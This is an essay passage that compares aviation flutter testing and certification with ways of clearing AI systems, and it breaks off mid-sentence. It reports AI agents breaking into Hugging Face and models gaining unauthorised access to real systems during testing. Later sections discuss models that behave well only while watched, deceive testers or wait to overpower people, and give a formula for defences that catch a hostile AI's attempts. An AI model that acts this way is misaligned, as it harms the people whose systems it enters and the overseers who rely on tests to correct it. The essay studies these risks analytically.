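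The manufacturer submits its calculations and its ground and flight test results, and the regulator decides whether together they satisfy the rule. Following the circular does not guarantee approval, because the FAA can ask for more if it finds that the recommended methods are not enough for a particular aircraft. Airlines then operate the aircraft below a speed limit that is lower than the dive speed, so in normal service they stay well inside the conditions that the test crews have flown.

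## The case for clearing learned systems by staged testing

Engineers clear an aircraft by starting in the conditions they trust most, measuring what happens and going further only when the results are good. They have never had to calculate everything about the aircraft first. Supporters of staged testing think developers can clear learned systems in much the same way.

Expanding use in small steps limits how many serious failures a developer should expect at each stage. Suppose people use a system for n sessions without a serious failure. If every session carries the same small chance p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. That drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, so the developer can be fairly confident that p is lower. If the next stage has ten times as many sessions, the developer should then expect at most about 30 failures in it. A developer who jumped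 straight to 10,000 times as many sessions could face 30,000. This calculation works without a theory of what causes the failures, provided the new sessions resemble the old ones.

### Envelope expansion for AI

In *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023), Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former Air Force flight test engineer, proposed that AI developers borrow from military flight testing. He began with the Pentagon's standard for flying qualities, which gives numbers for control sensitivity and aircraft stability and covers both the aircraft alone and the aircraft with a pilot in the loop. O'Connor wanted AI developers to share their failures until they could write comparable standards, with stricter ones for a medical system than for a program that picks recipes.

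O'Connor also wanted tests to use realistic tasks, because parts that work separately can fail together. For AI, that means following a system from its training data to the ways people deploy and modify it. Testers should push towards the limits only after that, in a process flight engineers call envelope expansion. Flight testers start in the "heart of the envelope", where they have the most confidence in the design and the modelling. A first flight is often only a take-off, a circuit of the airfield and a landing. Each later flight is a little more demanding, and the results set the limits for ordinary pilots. An AI developer could build such limits into the software, or at least have it alert the operator when someone exceeds them.

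O'Connor acknowledged that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and that it may keep changing if the system keeps learning. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a system can misbehave well inside its limits. O'Connor did not know whether AI is inherently harder to analyse or whether its testers just lack the right instruments and decades of experience, but took some hope from medicine, where researchers have learned a lot about the human body despite its complexity.

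Each added dimension multiplies the number of test points. Testing five values each of speed, altitude, fuel and payload takes 625 points, about the scale of the F-14's 489 sweeps. With 20 dimensions, the same approach takes about 95 trillion. Flutter engineers test fewer than 625 points where they can, because they can calculate which combinations are dangerous. O'Connor does not discuss flutter, but the phrase "heart of the envelope" makes sense only with some model of where the heart is.

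In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a later study for Microsoft Research, Paul Alp adds that a test needs a standard to measure against. He writes that aircraft manufacturers test to develop a design, to verify that it works and is robust, to show a regulator that it complies with the rules, and to check that each finished aircraft matches the design. They can sometimes show compliance by analysis or inspection instead, but testing remains central, and the regulations largely determine what the tests are for.

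Checking each finished product should be easier for AI than for aircraft, because every copy of a model's file is identical, whereas a single aircraft can have a fault the others lack. The Arava broke up because a mechanic had left one bolt loose. Showing compliance is harder for AI, since developers have mostly written the standards for their own models.

### Patching faults as they appear

In *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker expects alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people want of it, to develop as aviation safety did. There is no grand theory of why aircraft crash. When metal fatigue destroys an engine, regulators require inspections, and engineers move on to the next problem. They also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for warning signs, but they don't work out how to keep hypothetical craft, such as flying saucers,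 from crashing. Decker therefore opposes AI 2040, a plan to pause the development of highly capable AI while researchers study alignment.

The history of flutter supports about half of this. Boeing's fix for the E-6A was a patch, made only after the second fin had failed. But flutter has a general theory, which engineers apply to aircraft that have never flown. Without it, they would have discovered many more dangerous modes by losing aircraft.

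A commenter on Decker's post objected that AI 2040 would start the pause only once quite capable systems existed, so researchers would have real systems to study. The commenter also doubted that patching fixes the underlying fault. When developers train a system to behave well, they cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what they expect to see.

Another critic asked whether the method would work on Decker, an imagined slave of slow-witted demons who beat him for every mistake and escape attempt. He soon stops making mistakes. The demons conclude that the same treatment will control a million copies of him, all stronger than they are, and that more beatings will fix any new problems as they arise. But Decker would behave only until the copies could win.

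The critic argues that AI systems can be more like Decker than like an aeroplane, and cites an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The critic places AI systems somewhere between people and aircraft. Decker could reply that OpenAI found the problem and tightened its controls, which is how patching is supposed to work. That reply applies only to faults that a system does not hide from its testers.

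### What the Wright brothers measured

Writers on AI safety have also argued over how the Wright brothers learned to fly. Some say the brothers relied on trial and error, building and testing aircraft because no theory was good enough to guide them. Others reply that the brothers solved most of the problem without flying a powered aeroplane, because losing control of one might have killed them, as losing control of a glider had killed the pioneer Otto Lilienthal.

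The Wright brothers spent years on gliders before they added a motor. They sometimes flew a glider from the ground like a kite, and when they rode in it they stayed low, over sand. They found that the published aerodynamic tables were wrong, so they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. Even so, Orville later crashed during a demonstration and killed a passenger.

The two accounts imply different advice for an AI developer. A crash shows that one design failed, while a wind-tunnel measurement corrects a wrong number in a table, which improves every wing later designed from that table. Flutter trials are more like wind-tunnel measurements when they lead engineers to correct their model, as they did on the B-52.

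Staged testing is most convincing when each stage checks a prediction and improves the next one. One participant in the debate asked what AI's equivalent of a kite or a wind tunnel would be, and nobody had a clear answer.

### How developers stage their releases

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, already release some of them in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected partners, and then to the public.

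OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties these steps to what a model can do. If a model reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI will not deploy it without first sufficiently reducing the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. For cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

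OpenAI applied the stricter rule to its Astra model in August 2026, when early tests could not rule out that it was Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet its new security requirements. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reports that the release began on 3 September, at first only for businesses. By then, OpenAI said the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

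Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took more steps with its Mythos class of models:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff begin using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more |
| 9 June | The public gets Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards |
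| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for everyone after a US government order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new safeguard |

Before the February step, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. Further testing showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this ability to repair software, and attackers could use it to break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) therefore gave the model only to organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company planned to refine its safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering Mythos-level abilities widely.

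On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built the safeguards needed for general access. A week later it called its own safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. Most likely, it settled for safeguards that were strong but imprecise. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, and they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

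Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the classifiers and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards finding one in a brief trial.

The order of 12 June followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) answers that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

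This was an unusual envelope expansion by the standards of flight testing. Anthropic's partners were vetted defenders, so their work showed what the model could do but little about how well the safeguards would withstand attackers, which Anthropic had to learn from separate tests. The model also changed along the way, since Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also meant the April stage to give defenders time to repair their software, because it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A restricted release can thus make the general release safer, whereas a slow test flight does not calm the air for the next one.

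### What the argument has to assume

Staged testing makes sense only if little can go wrong in the early stages. A flutter test risks the crew's lives and one aircraft. Events in 2026 cast doubt on the assumption that an AI developer risks even less by testing a model internally. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during internal tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. The first stage of testing for such a model, its equivalent of the heart of the flight envelope, may have to be much more isolated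 than ordinary use by staff.

Each stage must also give the developer evidence about the next. The damping of a wing at 400 knots is evidence about its damping at 410 knots because engineers know how the two are related. It is far less clear how much a model's good conduct with 200 vetted organisations indicates about its conduct with the public. The step up in scale was also very large. Ten days after Anthropic expanded Glasswing, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

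Learned systems are getting harder to measure. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that, by Anthropic's own admission, the tests no longer measured much. The company had to rely more on past trends and staff impressions. Late in the evaluation, it also found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model.

Finally, the developer must be able and willing to stop. Stopping is technically easy while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers after receiving the government's order. A developer that has published a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot withdraw the model.

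Companies' willingness to hold back is harder to count on, but there are some good signs. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although its own safety policy did not require it. But Anthropic stopped offering Fable 5 only when ordered to, and it argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Decker warns that a company that slows down lets its rivals catch up. Flutter crews face a milder version of this pressure when they are tempted to skip speed points.

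## The case for clearing only fixed components with bounded uses

Aviation regulators are stricter than the developers who release their models in stages. They would clear a learned component only if its developer freezes it after training, defines the conditions it will operate in and shows that its data cover them. Where a failure could do serious harm, they also look for a conventional system that can take over. Aviation had reason for this caution well before modern neural networks, because engineers had flown controllers that adjusted themselves in the air, and one of them contributed to a fatal accident in 1967.

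### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. At the top of its climb, the air was so thin that its control surfaces had almost no effect. A few minutes later, lower down, a small movement of the same surfaces could overload the aircraft. No single gain (the amount of surface movement a controller commands for a given error) suited both conditions. The third X-15 therefore had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, which set its own gain. It raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the loop was close to instability, and then held the gain near that level.

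On 15 November 1967 Michael Adams flew this aircraft to 266,000 feet. An electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment had degraded the controls, and Adams seems to have misread an instrument and turned the aircraft sideways to its path. It went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound and came out at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving into thicker air, where the controller needed to reduce its gain. Instead the pitch control went into a large, sustained oscillation, which kept the gain from coming down. The aircraft broke up at around 60,000 feet under more than 15 times the force of gravity, killing Adams.

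The investigators blamed the accident mostly on events before the spin, and the aircraft had flown 64 times before with the same controller. But the last part of the flight shows a weakness in the method. The MH-96 used a small oscillation as its measure of how much gain was safe, and the oscillation after the spin was of a different kind. In 2010, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky re-examined the accident and found that an adaptive controller based on later theory stayed stable in simulation.

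### A proof that left something out

By 1980 control theorists could prove that some adaptive rules were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein, 1985) showed that such rules could fail on a machine only slightly different from the one in the proof.

In their example, u is the controller's order and y is the measured response. The designer assumes that the machine obeys

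y′ = −y + 2u,

where the prime stands for the rate of change, but does not know the numbers −1 and 2 in advance. The machine should respond to a command r in the same way as a reference model, yₘ′ = −3yₘ + 3r. The controller orders u = kᵣ·r − kᵧ·y. The match would be perfect with kᵣ = 1.5 and kᵧ = 1, and the controller looks for these gains by watching the error e = y − yₘ:

kᵣ′ = −γ·r·e

kᵧ′ = γ·y·e

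The positive constant γ sets how fast it adapts. To prove stability, take the quantity

V = e² + (2/γ)·[(kᵣ − 1.5)² + (kᵧ − 1)²].

V cannot be negative, and under the assumed equation it falls at a rate of 6e². So the error and both gains stay bounded, and the error converges to zero for any bounded command.

Now suppose that the real machine has a slight lag, so that it receives v instead of u:

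y′ = −y + 2v

v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u

The lag dies out about 15 times as fast as the response the designer modelled, so a slow test would hardly reveal it. But with r at zero and kᵧ held fixed, the two equations combine into

y‴ + 31y″ + 259y′ + (229 + 458kᵧ)·y = 0.

This is stable only if 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458kᵧ, so kᵧ must stay below about 17. The designer's equation was stable for every positive kᵧ, so nothing in the rule keeps kᵧ from going past 17.

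A small vibration in the measurement is enough to push it there. If the command is constant, the rule for kᵣ makes the average response match the reference, but the vibration remains as an error the controller cannot remove. The average of y·e is then the average square of the vibration, which is always positive. For a vibration of amplitude A, kᵧ climbs at an average rate of γA²/2. With γ = 1, time in seconds and A staying at 0.1, the climb from 1 to 17 would take nearly an hour, and the response could look normal for most of that time.

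Rohrs and colleagues also made the system unstable with the command r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t). At that frequency, the lag makes the response move exactly opposite to the oscillating part of the command. The controller responds by raising both gains, which makes the opposite motion larger.

This lag is a simple case of unmodelled dynamics, the same problem that makes flutter flights necessary. Later designers added protections, such as stopping the adaptation when the error is small or limiting the range of each gain. But to choose those limits well, designers need some idea of what their equations leave out.

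### Neural networks in flight

In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that kept adapting in flight. The networks added corrections to a conventional controller's commands, and the pilot could switch back to the aircraft's ordinary control laws. Engineers simulated two kinds of failure. In one, they froze a stabilator, which is half of the horizontal tail. In the other, they changed how the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, moved with the angle of the airflow, which made the aircraft less stable.

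Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that, with the frozen stabilator, the networks generally improved the response in pitch, but pilots flying in formation tended to set off an oscillation in roll. Bosworth reported in 2008 that, with the altered canards, the networks improved the stability margins but kept changing with further manoeuvring and did not settle.

A changing controller is also harder to check for interaction with the aircraft's structure, which is what brought back the KC-135's tail instability. Engineers can shake a parked aircraft with its controller switched on and see whether the control loop strengthens any vibration mode. That test covers only the gains the controller has during the test. If the controller can learn new gains, engineers have to test the most extreme ones it could reach or restrict what it can learn.

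The machine-learning agents that have flown on the X-62A, a modified F-16, are much more capable than the F-15's networks. They learned air combat in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards good results. In December 2022 they flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours over 12 flights. In September 2023 they fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming as close as 2,000 feet. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft during a similar flight in May 2024.

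Safety pilots were on board throughout and could switch the agents off, though they did not need to during the dogfights. The X-62A also monitors its own flight and hands control back to the pilots if it exceeds set limits. These safeguards let the team change more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The programme is good evidence that an agent can fly with a conventional system standing by, but much weaker evidence that anyone could clear the agent alone.

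### Rules still in draft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in March 2024 with detailed guidance on learned components. The paper applies to models that are "frozen" by the time of approval and excludes any that keep learning in service. It also limits how much may depend on the models it covers.

Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause. Level A is the most critical, and level D covers minor effects. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) illustrates the grades with an automatic landing system. An error in the aircraft's pitch angle could be catastrophic, so the pitch function is at level A and may fail no more than once in a billion approaches. Failure to detect the runway is at level C, with a limit of one in 10,000. EASA will not at first accept learned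 parts at levels A or B. It will accept models that learned from unlabelled data only at level D.

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The public had three months to comment, according to Unmanned Airspace. In *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, Bailey (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026 the agency released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in August.

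Two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a joint standard for learned components, called ARP6983 or ED-324. In 2020 the chairman of the SAE committee, Mark Roboff, expected an accepted way to certify AI by the autumn of 2022, according to Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer later reported in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the first edition was due in mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D. The committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

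The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which changes in use, and will begin with learned AI. Its best-known case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence was needed without putting a flight at much risk. They agreed on a way to show compliance, and the network received no leniency for being only part of a larger system.

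The FAA also objects that the committee's draft standard puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model behaves. The agency wants measurements of the finished model, including its expected error and how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. A flutter engineer would probably agree, since even a well-run design office still has to vibration-test its aircraft.

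### Why the component has to be frozen

Durand and colleagues exclude models that keep learning because the aircraft would then be flying with a model nobody had verified. Freezing the gains also removes the drift that Rohrs and colleagues found. If an engineer fixes kᵧ at 5, no vibration can push it past 17. The unmodelled lag remains, so a controller frozen at 20 would be unstable, but a test would quickly show this. A controller that passed would have the same gains on its next flight.

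Besides the trained model, the developer has to freeze the version installed in the aircraft and the hardware and software that run it. Developers train a model on large computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft, sometimes removing parts that seem unused. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA's rules, recommends that the developer measure the model's performance again after the conversion. EASA wants a new analysis if the hardware or software that runs the model changes, because an approval for one platform does not automatically carry over to another.

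### Known conditions and data that cover them

Engineers normally check software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and measuring how much of the code their tests have exercised. Neither method works well on a neural network. Its parameters do not correspond to requirements, and every calculation uses nearly every part of the network, so a single test can exercise all of it.

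The examples in the training data largely serve as a learned component's specification, so regulators want to know whether they are the right examples. Regulators can't judge this until they know where the component will operate. EASA calls the description of those operating conditions the operational design domain, and it has the same purpose as an aircraft's envelope. It lists conditions such as weather, lighting and distance, the permitted range of each, and any links between them.

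In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel worked through the small case of a network that finds signs beside runways and taxiways in camera images. The network must work in clear visibility and normal lighting, on signs less than 75 metres away and no more than 20 degrees to either side. They used a flight simulator to generate images from four airports and kept 500 of them for training and testing. They also took about 50 frames from real cockpit videos. This can be enough at level D, but if the aircraft used the network to steer, it would be hard to argue that 50 real frames represent the world's airports.

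Agogino and colleagues say that such data must be relevant to the task, be accurately labelled, and cover the whole domain in realistic proportions. These aims can conflict. If a dangerous sign appears in one image out of a thousand, a network that never reports it can still be 99.9 percent accurate. A developer may therefore include the sign more often than it would appear in service, which makes the data less representative.

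The developer then has to show that the model generalises, meaning that it performs as required on inputs from the domain that it has not seen. Nobody can measure its error on all future inputs, so engineers use a separate test set in their place:

generalisation gap ≈ error on the test set − error on the training set

This works only if the test set resembles real use and played no part in training. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate quality or certification team keep the test images so that the developers never see them.

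Regulators also ask for robustness, which means that a small change in the input should not upset the output. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, gives a common definition. A network N that assigns labels is robust at an input x₀ if

N(x) = N(x₀) for every x within a distance δ of x₀.

Automated tools can prove this for small networks, but they have trouble with large ones. Each proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one input. A developer who proves it for a thousand images still has no proof for an image far from all of them.

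Even a careful developer may not know how to draw the boundary. EASA requires developers to define the operating domain but gives no further guidance on how to do so, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, offers a method. The flutter rules also specify a 15 percent speed margin beyond the dive speed. It is unclear what 15 percent beyond "clear visibility" would mean for a camera, or whether a network that works in clear visibility would fail gradually or suddenly just outside it.

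### Something else to take over

EASA accepts that developers may never be able to explain everything inside a learned model, and wants other measures for the remaining risk. One arrangement that NASA's researchers recommend puts three conventional parts around the model. A monitor checks the model's inputs and outputs, and must do so without disturbing the system. If the monitor finds a violation, a switch replaces the model with a simpler backup that engineers have verified by ordinary methods.

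The F-15 and the X-62A both used versions of this arrangement, which lets a developer get some benefit from a model without proving that the model is always right. The landing system that Durand and colleagues describe never moves the controls directly, and conventional software limits and checks its network's output.

But a monitor needs a rule it can check. Goodloe points out that software can easily check whether a learned autopilot has kept the aircraft inside a permitted area. It cannot check whether a network was right to label a picture a Persian cat, because nobody has written a rule for what counts as a picture of a Persian cat. Learned systems are most useful for perception, where engineers often have to check the consequences of an answer because they cannot check the answer itself.

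The backup also needs time to act. If a learned controller began to feed energy into a flutter mode that oscillates three times a second, and the structure could fail within two or three cycles, the monitor and the backup would have about a second. Handing control to a person would take too long. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, says more generally that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role with training, alerts and a means of recovery.

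Some uses need more than one backup. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, studied a network that identifies which lights are plugged into an aircraft's electronics from how their voltage changes with current. For cabin lighting, confusing two colours is an inconvenience, but if the network mistakes another device for a light and the system powers it, it could start a fire. For emergency lighting, they concluded that the design must not depend on any single part, and that some parts must work in different ways so they do not all fail together.

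### What the view costs

These demands suit a network that reads runway signs. EASA, the FAA and NASA did not write them with chatbots in mind, and a frontier model would probably struggle to meet them because it has no natural boundary of use. People ask the same model to summarise a contract, plan a diet and repair a web server, so its developer cannot list the conditions it will meet and therefore cannot show that the data cover them. EASA suggests that authorities begin by asking an applicant what task a system is for, where its domain ends and what nobody should use it for. The developer of a frontier model can answer the last question with a list of banned uses, but cannot really say where the model's domain ends.

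Work supported by NASA and the FAA leads to the same difficulty. It proposes that any approved system should have three properties. The developer must have defined the right behaviour, the system must carry it out under foreseeable conditions, and any part of the system not needed for that behaviour must have no unacceptable effect. The third property is called innocuity. In conventional software, engineers can look for unneeded code and remove it. But a frontier model that an airline uses to answer baggage questions also has some knowledge of chemistry and hacking, and nobody knows how to remove that knowledge cleanly.

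Few frontier models could therefore qualify for clearance as they are sold today. The demands are hard to meet even in aviation. Luettig and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that commercial aircraft had no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. If a learned system would prevent accidents, excluding it leads to avoidable deaths. Durand and colleagues argue similarly against allowing only models that people can interpret, because that rule would exclude some models that could make flying safer.

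### Clearing a use instead of a model

Supporters of the view can reply that regulators do not need to clear a whole model. Dmitriev and colleagues put the same frozen network to three uses. In the first, at level D, it reads signs aloud to a pilot, who can also see them. In the second, at level C, it warns the pilot about a "do not enter" sign and brakes if the pilot does not react. In the third, at level B or A, it guides an aircraft that has no pilot. Dmitriev and colleagues could meet the existing standards only for the first use.

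A company could treat a frontier model in a similar way by fixing one version, accepting only certain kinds of request and having conventional software check the output before anything acts on it. The result would be much less useful than the general model, but the company could state what it was for. Goodloe recommends roughly this priority for aviation, arguing that engineers should first build the learned systems for which they can write a checkable specification, such as collision avoidance, and leave the others to research.

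EASA allows a further exception for AI tools that organisations use in their work. A tool may not need its own approval if someone independently checks everything it produces. This exception could cover even a very general model, provided that checking its work is practical. An engineer can check one proposed maintenance schedule line by line, but not ten thousand in a day, and an engineer who has found no mistakes in the first thousand may stop looking carefully.

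Roboff proposed a bolder alternative, testing AI the way examiners test pilots. On a check ride, the practical test for a licence, the examiner watches the pilot fly and does not inspect the pilot's neurons. Ground school and flight training supply the rest of the evidence. Roboff compared suitable training data to ground school, and simulator tests to the check ride. This kind of examination might suit a general-purpose system better, since a pilot's licence also covers situations that no one has listed.

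Goodloe doubts that the comparison holds. A pilot's examiner can assume a good deal of human experience and maturity, and some professions add years of apprenticeship in which unsuitable candidates drop out. Nobody understands these human qualities well enough to test for them in a machine. A short check ride works partly because pilots resemble one another, so examiners have a fair idea of what a good performance implies about the rest of a pilot's flying. They have no track record from which to make the same judgment about a new kind of model.

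Regulators may also clear a wider range of systems as they gain experience. EASA's draft third issue already covers methods and degrees of automation that the second left out, and the agency's programme for a conference in September 2026 included large language models. But a frontier model is harder to freeze than a sign reader. Its parameters can stay fixed while its behaviour changes with the text it has received, and if it keeps notes for later tasks, those notes can change that text over weeks. The X-15's controller also had a fixed design, but its gain changed in flight. To clear such a model as a fixed component, a developer would probably have to erase its notes between tasks or strictly limit what it could store.

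## The case that trials cannot clear a system able to act against its testers

Staged release and the clearance of fixed components both assume that a system's response to a test does not depend on the test's purpose. Flutter engineers can rely on this assumption because an airframe has no aims. If a pilot kicks the rudder at 400 knots, the tail vibrates as it would after any other blow of the same strength, whether or not engineers are watching.

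A capable AI system may have aims that its developers did not intend, which may give it a reason to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. One participant in the debate about the Wright brothers remarked that the brothers never had to fear that a fleet of aeroplanes would fly safely until the jet age and then crash together on purpose.

A system "aims" for something here if it calculates and plans towards it, as a chess program does towards checkmate, whether or not it is conscious. Training could produce unintended aims because it rewards outputs, and two systems with different aims can produce the same outputs. One may pursue what its developers want, while the other pursues something else and does what they want because that is useful for now. If both pass every test, training does not select the first over the second.

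People who hold this view argue that training shapes a system only in the respects that its developers check. They compare the result to a tiger's coat, which evolved to hide the tiger from deer. Deer see orange poorly, so the coat could stay bright orange to human eyes.

Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI risk, thinks breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers choose what to train for. Christiano expects that if people had carefully bred humans for friendliness, it would have lasted even as human abilities grew well past their present level. Another critic points out that training tends to find simple rules that fit the data, so the number of bad rules that would also fit proves little. The dispute then depends on whether the simplest rule that fits is the one the developers wanted, which nobody has settled.

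### Why good test results may mislead

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research. He writes that companies crash test cars and drivers try new models on quiet roads, which reveals most serious faults. A fault that these tests miss usually causes a handful of accidents and a recall.

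Karnofsky gives four reasons why AI tests may be less informative:

- A system that seems to have stopped deceiving its testers may only have become better at it. The cyclist Lance Armstrong looked clean through seven Tour de France wins.
- Testers see how a system behaves while they can still modify it or shut it down. King Lear judged his daughters under similar conditions, and they changed once he had given up the throne.
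- The systems that researchers most need to study do not exist yet, so they work on weaker ones, much as if medical researchers could experiment only on mice.
- Systems far more capable than people may be so unfamiliar that methods which worked on earlier ones fail without anyone noticing.

Volkswagen's engines were a simple example of the King Lear problem. The company programmed them to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on real roads and by working out what the hidden program did. An AI developer may have neither option. The equivalent of a road test would be a real opportunity to take power from people, which nobody should offer, and the developer may not understand the network well enough to find the equivalent of the hidden program.

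### The dispute over safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They are common for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and some people want AI developers to write them too. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, questioned the idea in *Buck's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2019. Shlegeris argued that safety engineers mostly deal with very complicated systems, whereas the danger from AI comes from an adversary, either the AI itself or a person using it. An AI system's overall layout may be fairly simple, but its main components are hard to understand.

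Another commenter, apparently Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt, explained how AI systems differ from aircraft. An aircraft has a huge number of parts that engineers can understand and test, and they mainly need to know whether the parts fail rarely enough. An AI system may be a single opaque model with some tools, and the failures that matter would begin inside the model. The commenter thought a closer comparison was insider threat reduction, which is how an organisation protects itself against disloyal staff.

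Adam Scholl replied that the difference was a "skill issue". Scholl agreed that nobody yet knows how to keep AI systems from becoming adversarial, and that strong safety cases will be hard to make until somebody does. But alignment research originally set out to gain that skill, and Scholl sees the gap between what developers can show about an AI system and what engineers can show about an aeroplane as a measure of how much of the research is missing. Shlegeris agreed that the situation was horrifying, and admitted to having taken for granted that AI systems must count as adversaries. Scholl is not optimistic about closing the gap with present methods, and in another comment put the chance that they could even suffice at about 15 percent.

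Seth Herd suggested requiring safety cases now, while they are easy to make, so that developers of truly dangerous systems would later be unable to make one without real progress. Shlegeris doubted that competing companies and countries would wait. The later post *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that such a case might have to show that the existential risk a company poses over its lifetime is below 0.25 percent. The commenter who proposed the insider comparison thought that a developer of powerful but opaque models could probably reduce the risk to between 1 and 5 percent.

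Flutter is harder than most aircraft hazards to predict from an understanding of the separate parts. On the E-6A, the actuator, spar and tab together destroyed the fin, and engineers discovered this interaction only by flying the whole aircraft. So an AI model's opacity does not by itself rule out similar trials. The more serious objection is that the model might act against its testers.

The insider comparison leads to a different kind of trial. Shlegeris models a hostile AI that makes repeated attempts at something disastrous. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, the developer catches it with probability c, and otherwise it fails unnoticed and the AI tries again. The chance W that the AI eventually succeeds then satisfies

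W = s + (1 − s − c)·W, so W = s/(s + c).

If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the developer catches nine, W is 10 percent. If the developer catches 18, W falls to about 5 percent. Using this model, the developer can assume the worst about the AI's aims and test the defences, such as by having people or other AI models play the attacker. Shlegeris's work often assumes that the AI knows exactly which defences are in use and that its copies can coordinate. The result would clear the defences around the AI without showing that the AI itself is trustworthy, and it would hold only as long as the stand-in attackers were about as capable as the AI.

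### No safe speed just beyond the last one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can correct their mistakes only until an AI becomes able to overpower people. Developers have to do all their testing before then, but the first test that really matters comes afterward. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs, although they can at least build another if it fails.

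Applied to envelope expansion, their argument implies that no safe speed lies just beyond the last one tested. A flight crew can follow the trend in a wing's damping from one speed to the next, but a system that waits for a good opportunity may show no trend at all. Suppose it would gain G by acting against its developers and lose L if they stopped it, and let p be its chance of success. Acting pays on average only if

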